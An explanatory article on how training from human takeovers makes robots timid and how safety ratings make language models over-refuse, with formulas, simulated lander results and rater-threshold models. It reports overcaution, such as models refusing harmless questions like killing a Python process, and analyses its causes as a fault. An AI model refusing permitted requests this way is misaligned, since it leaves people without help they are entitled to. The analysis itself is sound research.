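# Takeover-induced timidity in robots and over-refusal in language models

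## How takeovers and safety ratings become training signals

People often correct a learning machine by reacting to what it does, without writing down what they want. A person watching a robot may press a stop button or seize the controls, which is called a takeover or intervention. A person reviewing a language model may mark one of its responses as unsafe. Developers use both reactions as training data, and both can make the machine more cautious than anyone wanted. In takeover-induced timidity, a robot learns from training on takeovers to avoid useful, acceptably safe behaviour. In over-refusal, a language model refuses a request that it could have answered safely and helpfully.

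In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lander under an automated supervisor that stopped the craft only when it descended too fast near the ground. When trained only to avoid being stopped, the lander became timid and learned to stay away from the ground.

The usual example of over-refusal comes from programming, where to "kill" a process means to make a running program quit. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 thread on the forum Hacker News titled "Claude 2.1 Refuses to kill a Python process", about an Anthropic model. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses the same phrase as an example of a safe question containing a word with a second, violent meaning. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (a standing instruction placed before every conversation), refused 28% of such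 questions outright and another 24% in part. Safety training doesn't have to produce these refusals. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) prints a safety-trained model's answer to the Python question, including terminal commands.

The likeness between the lander and the assistant is an inference, because Pronovost and colleagues trained only simulated robots and Röttger and colleagues tested only language models. Whether the two failures share a cause depends on how a human reaction becomes a training signal in each setting.

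In both cases, training changes the system's policy, which is the rule that turns a situation into an action. The lander's policy takes in position and speed and outputs engine thrust. A language model's policy takes in the conversation so far and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. A reward is a number that grades an action or a finished result, and reinforcement learning is trial-and-error training that shifts the policy toward actions with a higher total reward. Whoever supplies the reward determines what the system is trained to achieve, even if they don't see that as their job.

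Task objectives and risk attitudes are easy to confuse. The task objective is what the system ought to achieve, including the safety the task actually requires. For example, a lander has to land gently, and an assistant has to help programmers but not poisoners. A risk attitude is how heavily a supervisor or rater weighs a possible bad outcome against the value of getting the task done. Two supervisors may agree that a descent has a 5% chance of ending in a crash, yet one presses the button to take over while the other waits. They differ in their intervention threshold, the estimated chance of failure above which a person takes over or, when judging text, prefers a refusal. The training log records only that the button was pressed, so a takeover caused by a dangerous descent can look the same as one caused by a nervous supervisor.

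### What a takeover becomes

In DAgger, an early algorithm for teaching robots interactively, the robot drives while an expert must supply the correct action for every state it visits, sometimes without the expert's steering affecting the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argued in *HG-DAgger* that people label badly under those conditions because they rely on feeling the system respond. In their alternative, human-gated DAgger, the robot drives until the expert judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The expert then takes the wheel, steers back to safety and returns control.

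The formal version is short. Let *P* be the set of permitted states, and let *g(x)* equal 1 when the current state *x* lies outside *P* and 0 otherwise. The car then follows

π(x) = g(x) · π_human(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_robot(o),

where *o* is the robot's observation of *x*, usually poorer than what the human can see. Only the moments with *g(x)* = 1 enter the training data. The important detail is the definition of *P*, which contains the states that are safe as the human expert judges them. There is no independent test of danger. The boundary of *P* reflects the real hazards of the road and the expert's risk attitude at once.

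This teaching method worked when Kelly and colleagues used it to train a car to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. They began with 10,000 expert action labels from ordinary demonstrations, then ran five rounds of training with up to 2,000 more labels in each. In tests on a real car facing simulated obstacles, the resulting policy never collided or left the road, while a policy trained only to copy demonstrations collided once and left the road six times. They warn that the amount of driving was too small for firm conclusions. The tests also mainly measured collisions and road departures, which would not show whether the car had become needlessly hesitant.

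HG-DAgger uses a takeover only as a demonstration to copy. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows that the behaviour before a takeover can also provide training signals. Suppose a small racing car drifts towards the edge of a track, and the expert takes control, recovers and lets go. The recovery can serve as a demonstration, and the moments just before the takeover can count as bad. The long stretch before that, when the expert watched without intervening, can count as good enough, even where the expert would have driven differently.

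Spencer and colleagues turned these interpretations into constraints on a learned cost score. Good-enough actions must score below a fixed threshold, bad actions must score above it, and the action the expert chooses during a recovery must score lower than every alternative.

A policy that copies an expert's actions also picks up the style of those actions. In Spencer and colleagues' experiment with a one-tenth-scale car and a human expert, a policy trained only on recoveries learned to avoid collisions but weaved, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217 compared with 0.0114 for the human's own driving. They attributed this to the data, which consisted largely of abrupt rescues. Adding the other two readings lowered the score to 0.0135, but the car then needed more expert samples before it reliably avoided collisions (311 compared with 223).

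When a takeover counts as a penalty, researchers have to decide how many earlier steps to penalize, because the person takes the wheel only after the mistake. Spencer and colleagues penalized the last 15 steps, about three metres of driving. Pronovost and colleagues instead gave a reward of −1 at the step where a stop occurred and 0 everywhere else, and let reinforcement learning spread the penalty to earlier steps. The lander's training discounted future reward by a factor of 0.99 per step, so an action that leads to a stop 50 steps later still receives about 60% of the penalty. Going back too many steps plausibly penalizes harmless actions as well, though Spencer and colleagues report only that badly chosen windows gradually erode the advantage over plain copying.

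Of the three approaches, reading silence as approval makes the fullest use of the data, since every uneventful minute counts as feedback. It also labels as good enough any behavior that doesn't prompt the supervisor to intervene. The human expert in the small-car experiment had instructions to intervene over collisions and jerky steering, so a car that merely crept along would have given no cause for a takeover, and its creeping would have been recorded as good enough. This is an inference from the method; Spencer and colleagues did not report such a car.

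Some supervisors can only press an emergency stop. This signal records only that the robot was stopped, so the robot has no recovery to copy. It can learn only from the penalty when it is stopped and the implied approval when it isn't, unless the designer adds another source of information about the task.

### What a safety rating becomes

A safety rating goes through more steps before it reaches a language model. Suppose a model writes two responses to the question about the Python process, one giving the command and the other refusing on the ground that killing is wrong. A rater who is tired or unfamiliar with programming picks the refusal when asked which response is safer.

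That choice does not alter the assistant directly. It goes into a collection of comparisons on which the developer trains a reward model, a second model whose job is to score responses. In the usual set-up, the reward model gives each response a number *r*, and training adjusts those numbers so that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

fits the recorded choices. A gap of 2 points, for instance, corresponds to a predicted preference of about 88%. The reward model then scores responses that no human has rated. This is the purpose of having one, and it is also how one rater's slip about a Python process, if enough similar slips accompany it, can turn into a low score for helpful answers to other questions containing the word "kill".

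In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant responds to many prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and each update makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying far from the prior policy (the model's policy before this stage), so that the model does not drift into odd text that happens to score well. Pronovost and colleagues note that one of their robot objectives amounts to the same kind of fine-tuning, with the takeover penalty in place of the reward, and they cite a language-model paper for the comparison. This shared mathematics links the two settings, but it does not establish that robots and language models respond to it alike.

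Not every developer trains a separate reward model. Cui and colleagues mention direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons by treating them as a classification problem. The rater's choices matter just as much in this method.

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so a developer may use a safety classifier, a model that labels requests or responses as unsafe. The classifier can replace the human rater and supply the judgments used to train the reward model. The developer can also use it directly in reinforcement learning, reducing the reward whenever it flags a response. Alternatively, the classifier can be used outside training to block content once the assistant is in use. This does not change the policy, but the user sees only a refusal and may be unable to tell whether it came from the policy or the classifier.

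A classifier has something like an intervention threshold of its own. Cui and colleagues used AI moderators to decide which of their machine-written test questions were safe. They tried Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, but dropped it because its judgments were too conservative. Even the moderators they kept flagged some questions because of particular keywords. To catch these errors, they had a model without safety moderation answer the questions and then asked the moderators to judge the answers. They used the labels to build a test, not to train an assistant. But a developer who used a similarly overcautious moderator to label training data would presumably introduce the same bias into every comparison it labeled.

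A takeover cuts the action short, so the human never sees how it would have ended, whereas a rater normally judges a finished response. If a supervisor stops a descent that would have ended in a good landing, the data contain no record of that landing. Pronovost and colleagues make the related point that a mistaken stop hides every later state of the episode from the learner. A rater comparing responses can also object to a refusal by preferring the helpful answer, which a supervisor with only a stop button cannot do. Whether raters do this depends on what the developer asks them, and they have little reason to if they are asked which response is safer.

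### Three routes by which caution enters

Excess caution can get into either pipeline in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

A robot's supervisor with a low intervention threshold takes over in situations that were acceptably safe, and a rater with a low threshold marks harmless responses as harmful. In HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues measured the robot's uncertainty at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of those readings to set a cut-off between safe and risky states. This cut-off produced a sensible map of safe and risky states on the road, while a cut-off at a third of its value produced an overly conservative map. They lowered the cut-off by hand, but a supervisor who took over at lower levels of uncertainty would also have lowered it, because it is calculated from the takeovers. They used the map only to assess the policy, not to steer the car.

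There is little direct evidence that taking over too readily makes behaviour timid. Spencer and colleagues varied the threshold at which a simulated expert intervened and found that an overly aggressive one made learning less efficient, which is a different problem from timidity. Pronovost and colleagues provide closer evidence. When their simulated supervisor also stopped descents of the kind an expert pilot makes, a method that drew on the prior policy still landed the craft, but approached the landing area more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy had. Whether this was timidity or sensible adjustment depends on how much the extra time matters.

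A takeover may also be justified but the correction too cautious. A supervisor may rightly prevent a collision but then steer much farther from the obstacle than necessary. Similarly, a developer may rightly want a model to refuse requests for poison but train it on sample refusals that avoid chemistry altogether. The policy learns by copying these examples. The jerky small car shows that robots copy the style of a rescue as well as its purpose. It is reasonable to infer that they copy caution in the same way, though the experiment did not test this. An emergency stop cannot teach excess caution this way because it provides no correction to copy.

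Finally, perhaps nobody labels excess caution as a fault. No one presses a stop button because a robot is slow, and a rater who looks only for harm will find none in a refusal. Röttger and colleagues observe that a model that refused every prompt would be perfectly harmless but useless. They also suspect that the safety data for Llama 2 showed words like "killing" mostly in unsafe contexts, though they could not check because the data were not public. If they are right, raters seldom had the chance to mark the refusal of a harmless question containing such words as a mistake.

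A second source of information about the task can fill this gap. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) studied emergency stops for robots that also received an ordinary reward signal. The stops then do not have to define the whole task, and a robot that avoids them by doing nothing misses any reward the task offers.

The lander had no such second signal, and its case separates the third route from the other two unusually clearly. Pronovost and colleagues placed the stopping zone in states that their expert pilot never entered, so the supervisor was not too quick to intervene by the expert's standard. It also only stopped the craft, without giving corrections that could have been too cautious. The craft still learned to avoid the ground, so a supervisor that was slower to intervene would not have fixed the problem.

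## Why avoiding takeovers or harm ratings does not specify the task

The lander that stayed away from the ground scored very well on the measure used to train it, because its supervisor rarely had reason to stop it. A lander that touched down gently every time would have scored no better. Pronovost and colleagues explain mathematically how such ties arise, and why a supervisor who judges well and stays calm can still end up with a timid robot.

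### How many policies the takeovers leave tied

The account starts from state-action visitation, which is the share of its time that a policy spends taking each action in each state. For a policy π, a state *s* and an action *a*,

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · P(s_t = s and a_t = a),

where the sum runs over time steps *t*, and P is the probability that the robot is in that state and takes that action at step *t*. The discount factor γ, which was 0.99 for the lander, makes early steps count slightly more than late ones. Multiplying by (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1.

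Now let φ(s, a) be the chance that the supervisor presses the stop button when the robot takes action *a* in state *s*. The expected takeover rate is

R(π) = Σ μ(s, a) · φ(s, a),

with the sum running over every pair of state and action. Suppose a lander spends 60% of its time high above the ground, 30% descending slowly near the ground and 10% dropping fast near the ground. If the supervisor stops half of the fast drops and nothing else, the takeover rate is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5% per step. A change in policy that cuts the fast drops to 5% of the time halves the rate, and it makes no difference whether the craft spends the time it saves on slow descents or on staying high.

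This happens because the takeover rate is a linear function of visitation. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the visitation patterns a robot can achieve form a many-dimensional solid with flat sides, like a cut gem. Minimizing a linear function over that solid is like setting the gem down on a table. It may touch the table at a single corner, along an edge or across a whole side. The points of contact make up the minimal-intervention face and correspond to the policies with the lowest possible takeover rate.

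Avoiding takeovers picks out one policy when the face is a single corner, but many policies tie when it is a whole side. For example, a rule that stops only fast descents near the ground leaves a very large face, which includes policies that land the craft gently, hover until time runs out, or drift off sideways.

Informativeness is how tightly the takeovers narrow this set to policies that do the task well. One way to measure it is by how badly the worst policy in the face performs the real task. The takeovers have specified the task if even that policy lands, but not if it never comes down. Nobody can search the whole face for its worst policy in a realistic problem, so Pronovost and colleagues trained landers on takeovers alone and used the results to gauge how much task information each simulated supervisor supplied.

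No rule for choosing within the face can replace the missing information. Suppose one customer wants the craft to land and another wants it to hover and photograph the ground. Both need it to avoid fast descents near the surface, so the same stop rule suits both and produces the same takeovers. Any procedure that uses only those takeovers must return the same policy to both customers, so at least one of them won't get the behavior they want.

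### A reward made only of takeovers

RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) trains on this kind of signal. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, with no reward for the task itself. They did this because people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision gives a poor demonstration of driving, but the timing of the braking is still a useful warning.

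Every policy in the minimal-intervention face receives the same total from these rewards. RLIF can therefore move a robot into the face, but it provides no basis for choosing among the policies there, just as if the task reward were zero everywhere.

The policy that training reaches then depends on where it started and on chance. Pronovost and colleagues found that separate RLIF runs under the same descent-rate rule produced visibly different landers, which they attributed to the underspecified objective. The landers' shared tendency to avoid the ground has a plausible but untested explanation. During training the craft picks its actions partly at random, so an unskilled lander that practises near the surface will sometimes break the speed limit. Staying high removes that risk immediately, whereas learning to land gently takes a lot of practice.

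A falling takeover rate is therefore weak evidence that a robot is improving. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that fewer interventions do not necessarily mean improvement if failures increase, and the RLIF landers are an example.

Luo and colleagues' claim that avoiding takeovers is enough assumes that the supervisor is more likely to step in when the robot's actions are bad for the task, not just when they are dangerous. Their main simulated supervisor compared the value (expected total future reward) of its own action with that of the robot's. If the robot's action was worse by more than a tolerance δ, the supervisor took over with a high probability, such as 95%. A second supervisor took over at random.

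The comparison shows that the timing of takeovers can be very informative. In a simulated walking task with supervisors about 20% as skilled as a reference expert, RLIF reached 103% of the reference score when takeovers depended on value and 19% when they came at random. In a pen-turning task with a robot hand, the success rates with the weakest supervisors were 64% with value-based takeovers and 28% with random ones. But the supervisor's judgement had to be good. When Luo and colleagues gave the walking supervisor with 20% skill a value estimate learned from a very weak expert's data, RLIF's score dropped from 103% to 34%.

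They also tried the method on a real robot arm with a human operator. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance, succeeding in all 20 test trials after six rounds of training that took about 20 minutes. It learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate after seven rounds. The operator intervened when the robot seemed to be performing poorly, so an arm that waited beside the hole would presumably have provoked a takeover. The training data also included five imperfect demonstrations at the start and the operator's corrections later, and an emergency stop would supply neither.

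Their theory describes the price of a more tolerant supervisor. The shortfall of the learned policy, compared with the best possible one, is at most

min(shortfall of the reference policy, shortfall of the supervisor's policy) + δ · ε / (1 − γ).

The supervisor judges the robot against the reference policy, which may be better than anything the supervisor can do. The term ε is how often the learned policy's actions differ from the supervisor's or from the reference policy's, whichever is larger. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.5, a tolerance of 0.1 can add as much as 5 points to the shortfall, and a tolerance of 0.5 can add as much as 25. The division by (1 − γ) accounts for losses that are too small to trigger a takeover but can recur at every step.

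This is only an upper limit, so it does not prove that a tolerant supervisor always gets a worse robot. A lemma in the appendix links tolerance to the face more directly. It states that the set of policies left by the takeovers shrinks as δ rises, but its proof shows that the set can only grow or stay the same, because every policy that satisfies a strict supervisor also satisfies a more tolerant one.

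### Adding a preference for the prior policy

If takeovers cannot settle the choice, something else has to. In RIFT, or residual intervention fine-tuning, Pronovost and colleagues used the policy that the robot already had. The robot maximises the discounted sum, over all steps, of

−φ(s, a) − w · KL(π, π₀).

Here π₀ is the prior policy, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from it. The weight *w* sets how much that distance counts. When *w* = 0, the second term disappears, leaving RLIF's objective.

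They show that this is the same as giving the robot a reward of

−φ(s, a) + w · log π₀(a | s),

together with a bonus, also scaled by *w*, for keeping its choice of actions varied. The logarithm turns the prior policy's habits into a reward. An action that the prior policy takes 80% of the time receives −0.22w, and one that it takes 20% of the time receives −1.61w. Among policies with the same takeover rate, the first term makes no difference, so the prior policy decides between them. A lander whose prior policy usually tries to land now has a reason to come down.

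The prior policy can come from copying demonstrations, training in a simulator or hand-written rules. It need not come with a reward function, because an existing algorithm called residual Q-learning can adjust the policy without access to one.

Takeovers must still point in a useful direction. Pronovost and colleagues derive a condition for this by comparing the robot's visitation with an expert's. To a first approximation, a small penalty on takeovers moves the robot towards the expert when

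Σ φ(s, a) · (μ_robot(s, a) − μ_expert(s, a)) > 0.

For the robot to improve, the supervisor must concentrate stops on actions that the robot takes more often than the expert would. Random stops should bring no improvement on average, and a supervisor who stops the robot whenever it is about to finish will make it worse. The result covers only small adjustments and does not guarantee that RIFT will match the expert.

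### What the simulations found

Pronovost and colleagues ran their experiments without human subjects. In most of them, the supervisor was a policy that had already learned the task with the true reward. It stopped the robot whenever the chosen action was worth less than the best one by more than a threshold *B*. For the game-like Lunar Lander environment, they set *B* to 5, 3 and 1 to create supervisors with low, medium and high informativeness. An episode counts as a success at 200 points, so even the most tolerant supervisor stopped the robot for single mistakes that were small by comparison. But a craft could still make many mistakes just below the threshold without being stopped.

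The prior policies came from copying demonstrations, and one of them succeeded in about half of its attempts. After training, the robots ran without a supervisor. RIFT had a higher success rate than RLIF across the lander experiments, and the gap was widest with the least informative supervisors. Results were similar for Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and Bipedal Walker, a two-legged one. The RLIF cheetah bounced up and down while moving forward slowly, and the RIFT cheetah ran faster and more efficiently. The explanation for hovering also fits the bouncing, since the supervisor had not punished that gait.

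The best value of *w* rose as the supervisor became less informative, as the theory predicts. Values within a factor of about 10 of the best one worked nearly as well, so *w* didn't need careful tuning.

Real supervisors react late, so Pronovost and colleagues also delayed the stops. RLIF landed successfully 62% of the time with no delay, 27% with a delay of 8 steps and 1% with a delay of 32. RIFT landed successfully at least 99% of the time at every delay, including 64 steps. RLIF probably did worse because a late stop penalizes the wrong action, and a robot with no other information has to treat that action as the mistake.

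Missed stops did little harm to RIFT for a simpler reason. If a supervisor overlooks 80% of the actions that deserve a stop, the average penalty shrinks to a fifth of its size but still applies to the same actions. RIFT landed 99% of the time with 80% of stops missed and 95% with 99% missed, compared with 31% and 20% for RLIF.

False alarms reduced success more. When they were frequent enough to give a good flight a 90% chance of being cut short, RIFT's success rate fell to 91%, compared with 67% for RLIF. At 99%, the two performed about the same, at 61% and 59%, with wide margins of error. These false alarms occurred at random on steps that did not warrant a stop, so hovering did not prevent them, and a craft that stayed in the air longer would have met more. The experiment therefore measures robustness to noise and provides little evidence about a supervisor who stops good landings in particular.

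In a different set of tests, which came closer to that case, Pronovost and colleagues replaced the value-based supervisor with simple rules about speed, height and horizontal position, including the descent-rate rule that produced the timid lander. The rules about horizontal movement showed a limit of RIFT as well. Some of its landers crashed because the rules did not penalise crashing and the prior policy had not learned to avoid it reliably. RIFT was also the method that landed slowly when the descent-rate rule covered the expert's own speeds, and some of its landers circled back for a second attempt after failing to land.

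Three experiments designed to fail show what the prior policy contributes. The most telling one used a prior policy trained from scratch on the takeover penalty alone. This policy succeeded roughly half the time, about as often as the one that had copied demonstrations, but with it RIFT did barely better than RLIF. RIFT's advantage therefore depended on the prior policy holding information about the task that the takeovers lacked, rather than on its skill. In the other two experiments, starting from a random policy made RIFT worse than RLIF, and setting *w* to 100 kept the robot so close to its prior policy that it did not improve.

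A robot can become timid because of how a programmer records an emergency stop, whatever the supervisor's attitude to risk. A stop ends the episode, and the obvious way to code this is to count no reward after it. Pronovost and colleagues tried this with the takeover penalty set to zero, so that the lander had no explicit reason to avoid being stopped. It learned to avoid takeovers anyway, and its success rate collapsed, because each stop removed all the reward it could have earned later. They fixed the problem by treating the stop as an interruption and still counting the estimated value of the next state.

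### A strict supervisor is not always a cautious one

The timid lander's supervisor was not nervous, so a robot's timidity can't always be blamed on a nervous supervisor or fixed by asking that supervisor to relax. Among the value-based supervisors, those with the lowest value of *B* tolerated the least, but they also supplied the most information about how to do the task.

The difference is what the supervisor is strict about. So far, "intervention threshold" has meant an estimated chance of failure. The threshold *B* is an amount of lost task value, and hovering loses value even though it is perfectly safe. Pronovost and colleagues give the example of three robots: one is about to hit a wall, one is heading down the wrong path with no danger nearby, and one is stuck. A supervisor who cares only about safety will stop only the first, while one who is strict about the task will stop all three.

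Having a supervisor stop the robot less often helps if the supervisor has been stopping acceptable landings, because it removes a false signal. If the supervisor has been stopping only dangerous descents, fewer stops let more danger through and leave the task just as unspecified. Asking the supervisor to stop the robot when it dithers would help more.

It is less certain how well people can supply such signals, because they have to estimate the value of every action, which the supervisors with low *B* knew. *Q-OIL* (2026) used data from real human takeovers, which did not consistently improve the robot's situation. A person who tries to be strict about task value may therefore make many mistaken stops along with the informative ones.

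The reason for each takeover matters too. *Physical AI* uses the example of a robot washing a cup, where an operator may step in to prevent a drop, to reposition the cup or to finish the wash. The robot could learn something different from each, but an emergency-stop signal would record all three as the same −1.

### Landing or hovering: a worked example

A one-step version of the problem makes the two kinds of failure easy to tell apart. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. A lander makes a single choice between landing and hovering, and its prior policy lands 80% of the time and hovers 20%. For a single step, the policy that maximises RIFT's objective is

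new probability of an action ∝ prior probability × exp(−takeover rate / w),

where ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

If the supervisor stops neither action, both exponentials equal 1 and the split stays at 80/20 for every positive value of *w*. At w = 0, which is RLIF, the objective gives the same score to always landing, always hovering and any mix of the two.

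Now suppose the supervisor stops 10% of good landings and never stops a hover. At w = 0.1, the weight on landing becomes 0.8 × exp(−1), or about 0.29, compared with 0.2 for hovering, so the new policy lands about 60% of the time. At w = 0.02, the weight on landing falls to 0.8 × exp(−5), or about 0.005, and the policy lands about 3% of the time.

| What the supervisor stops | Landings at w = 0.1 | Landings at w = 0.02 |
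|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| 10% of good landings | 60% | 3% |
| 10% of hovers | 92% | 99.8% |

When the supervisor never intervenes, landing and hovering score equally because the objective lacks information about the task. Even a slight preference for landing breaks the tie, and that preference can come from the prior policy or a small reward for touching down.

When the supervisor stops some good landings, these false alarms make the takeover signal strictly favour hovering, so a better learning algorithm makes the robot more timid. More data of the same kind would only confirm that landing carries a 10% penalty. A slight preference for the task is no longer enough, because it has to outweigh the penalty. With this prior policy, hovering overtakes landing once the supervisor stops more than about 14% of landings at w = 0.1, or about 3% at w = 0.02.

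The condition on visitation gives the correct result in each of these cases. If the expert always lands, stopping 10% of landings gives 0.1 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.02, so the penalty makes the robot's behavior less like the expert's. Stopping 10% of hovers gives +0.02, so the penalty makes it more like the expert's. With no stops, the result is zero.

Raising *w* reduces the effect of false alarms on landing, but it also preserves the prior policy's bad habits. Suppose that policy sometimes plunges towards the ground and the supervisor stops every plunge. At *w* = 0.1, a plunge keeps less than a twenty-thousandth of its original weight, while a landing that the supervisor stops 10% of the time keeps 37%. At *w* = 1, a plunge keeps 37%, which is far too much. The method works best when the supervisor stops dangerous actions almost every time and rarely stops good ones.

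The example also leaves out any third option, such as coming down more slowly. If a robot can do the task in a way that doesn't trigger false alarms, it may become somewhat less efficient without giving up the task.

### Answering or refusing

The arithmetic is the same for a language model choosing whether to answer or refuse as for a robot choosing whether to land or hover. Suppose the programmer asks how to kill a Python process, and the model's prior policy answers 80% of the time. If harm ratings penalise neither response, they give no reason to answer, and only the prior policy keeps the split at 80/20. If a safety classifier wrongly flags 10% of the answers and never flags a refusal, the model answers about 60% of the time at w = 0.1 and about 3% at w = 0.02.

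The formula carries over fairly easily to language models. Developers use the same kind of penalty for straying from the prior policy, and they can treat a complete response as a single action, so the one-step version arguably suits a language model better than it suits a lander. The rest of the comparison is inference, because the example uses an assumed rate, not a measured one, for how often raters flag harmless answers.

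The biggest gap concerns the form of the ratings. An emergency stop has a natural zero, which is the absence of a stop. Harmlessness data that record only which of two responses is worse have no such zero, so a rater who finds both responses harmless may still have to choose. Suppose that raters, asked which response is safer, pick the refusal 60% of the time only because refusing seems less risky. Under the reward-model formula given earlier, this produces a difference of about 0.4 points in favour of refusing. At w = 0.1, the share of answers drops from 80% to about 6%. The forced choice has turned a tie into a strict preference, even though no rater has called the answer harmful. This calculation is also illustrative, and it ignores the errors a reward model makes when it scores new responses.

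Another difference is that a developer can collect ratings of helpfulness as well as harm. The helpfulness ratings supply a task reward, so they can favour answering when the harm ratings are tied, and the RLIF case of pure avoidance no longer applies. False alarms in the harm ratings may still outweigh this reward.

The prior policy is also a less certain remedy. By analogy with the lander whose prior policy had learned only from takeovers, a language model that already refuses harmless questions before safety training would do little to reduce over-refusal. Evidence from both robots and language models is needed to establish whether a prior policy works in both settings.

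Small shifts in probability may also show up differently in robots and language models. In their tests, Pronovost and colleagues had each robot always take its most probable action instead of sampling. In the one-step example, a lander tested that way would land on every attempt even after its probability of landing had dropped to 60%. A language model that samples its responses would refuse a harmless question four times in ten if its probability of answering had dropped to the same level.

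## Models of when a supervisor or rater steps in

The lander example assumed that a supervisor stops 10% of good landings. How often a real supervisor does this depends on how likely and serious a crash seems, how much they mind crashes, and the downsides of stepping in. A simple rule combines these factors.

Suppose that taking over always prevents the failure and always costs the same amount *c* in effort and lost time. Letting the robot continue costs nothing if it succeeds and *H* if it fails. The person puts the chance of failure at *p* and gives harm *k* times its real weight. They take over when the expected harm, as they weigh it, is greater than the cost of stepping in:

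p · k · H > c.

The intervention threshold is therefore c / (k · H). With c = 1 and H = 20, a person with k = 1 takes over when the chance of failure passes 5%, and a person with k = 4 takes over at 1.25%.

In this rule, *k* represents risk attitude, while *H* and *c* describe the task. Based on the task alone, the threshold should be c / H, which is 5% here. If the second person stops a descent with a risk between 1.25% and 5%, that is a false alarm.

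### Different reasons for the same takeovers

A takeover log can't show that those stops were false alarms. A person with k = 4 facing a harm of 20 makes the same choices as a person with k = 1 facing a harm of 80, because the rule uses only the product of k and the harm. A person who finds taking over little trouble, or who overestimates the danger, also produces the same log.

| Why the person steps in at a true risk of 1.25% | *k* | *H* | *c* | Person's estimate of *p* | Threshold the task justifies |
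|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs harm heavily | 4 | 20 | 1 | Correct | 5% |
| Faces higher stakes | 1 | 80 | 1 | Correct | 1.25% |
| Can take over cheaply | 1 | 20 | 0.25 | Correct | 1.25% |
| Overestimates the danger | 1 | 20 | 1 | Four times too high | 5% |

A robot that adopts the 1.25% threshold is suitably careful in the second and third cases and timid in the other two. More takeovers of the same kind won't show which case applies.

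Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, studied the general problem of inferring a person's priorities from a series of yes-or-no decisions. The decisions could depend on four losses: those from acting and from holding back, each when action was necessary and when it wasn't. They proved that these losses affect the decisions only through one number, the probability at which the person switches from holding back to acting. Putting the losses from the takeover case into their formula gives c / (k · H), so by inference the choices can reveal only this threshold.

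The threshold itself is fairly easy to learn if the data include close calls and the researcher knows the true risks. To find it within a margin ε, with at most a chance δ of missing, a researcher needs about

ln(2/δ) / (d · ε)

decisions, where *d* measures how many of the cases have risks near the threshold. If the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, *d* is 1, and finding the threshold to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 370 decisions. Obvious cases don't help, because people with very different thresholds all stop a certain crash and all leave a certain success alone.

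*Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked ten people to move a robot's handle to a target 25 cm away in half a second. A screen showed the chance, from 10% to 90%, that the robot would push the handle sideways. People could relax or brace for the push in advance. Their choice involved the same trade-off as deciding whether to take over, between certain effort and possible failure, although the experiment had no takeovers.

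Five people braced almost regardless of the chance, and the other five braced more often as the chance rose. Afterwards, one of those who always braced said they trusted themselves more than the robot, and another said they cared only about succeeding. The first answer suggests a belief about *p* and the second suggests a high *k* or a low *c*, but the two people made similar choices.

Lin and colleagues fixed the value of success and the cost of failure at 1 each and estimated each person's cost of effort. The estimate was 0.01, the lowest value the fit allowed, for the five people who always braced, and 1.14 to 1.55 for the others. Because the stakes were fixed, someone who hated failing would also have received a low estimate, even if they did not find bracing easy.

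### What other evidence can settle

A researcher who knows the stakes independently has one fewer unknown. If a crash is 20 times as bad as a takeover, a person who steps in at a 1.25% risk of a crash must have a *k* of 4, provided that they judge the risk correctly. But the researcher has to measure *c* in the same units as *H*, and it is hard to put effort or embarrassment on the same scale as a repair bill. The repair bill may also leave out real harms, such as frightening a bystander, and the person's concern about these would then look like excess caution.

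Knowing the stakes also doesn't show whether the person's estimate of *p* is right. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) modelled people's choice between sending a delivery robot out by itself and delivering manually. In the fitted model, people with high trust used the robot for all simple deliveries but only 91% of complex ones. People with low trust used it for 51% of simple deliveries and 46% of complex ones. The robot succeeded equally often on both kinds, and the paper attributes the difference to people perceiving complex deliveries as riskier. A researcher who used the true success rate to calculate *k* would have mistaken this misjudgement for a stronger dislike of failure.

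Having several people judge the same episodes holds the stakes constant. If one person steps in at a 5% risk of harm and another at 1.25%, and the effort is the same for both, the second gives harm four times as much weight as the first. However, the comparison gives only this ratio. Weights of 1 and 4 with a harm of 20 fit the choices as well as weights of 0.25 and 1 with a harm of 80, so the comparison can't show whether the first person is careless or the second is nervous. If a training course has made every supervisor equally nervous, the comparison will show no difference between them.

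People who judge the same case may also differ in how well they can read it. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) developed a method for separating radiologists' preferences from their diagnostic skill in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*. They conclude that when cases reach radiologists more or less at random, the data may partially identify both, narrowing each to a range of values.

When nobody steps in, the outcome shows how dangerous the situation was, but the episodes a person leaves alone are the ones that looked safe to them. Courts have the same problem, because a judge can find out whether a defendant would fail to appear only by releasing them. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) showed that without further assumptions, some combination of preferences and private information can explain any pattern of decisions a judge makes.

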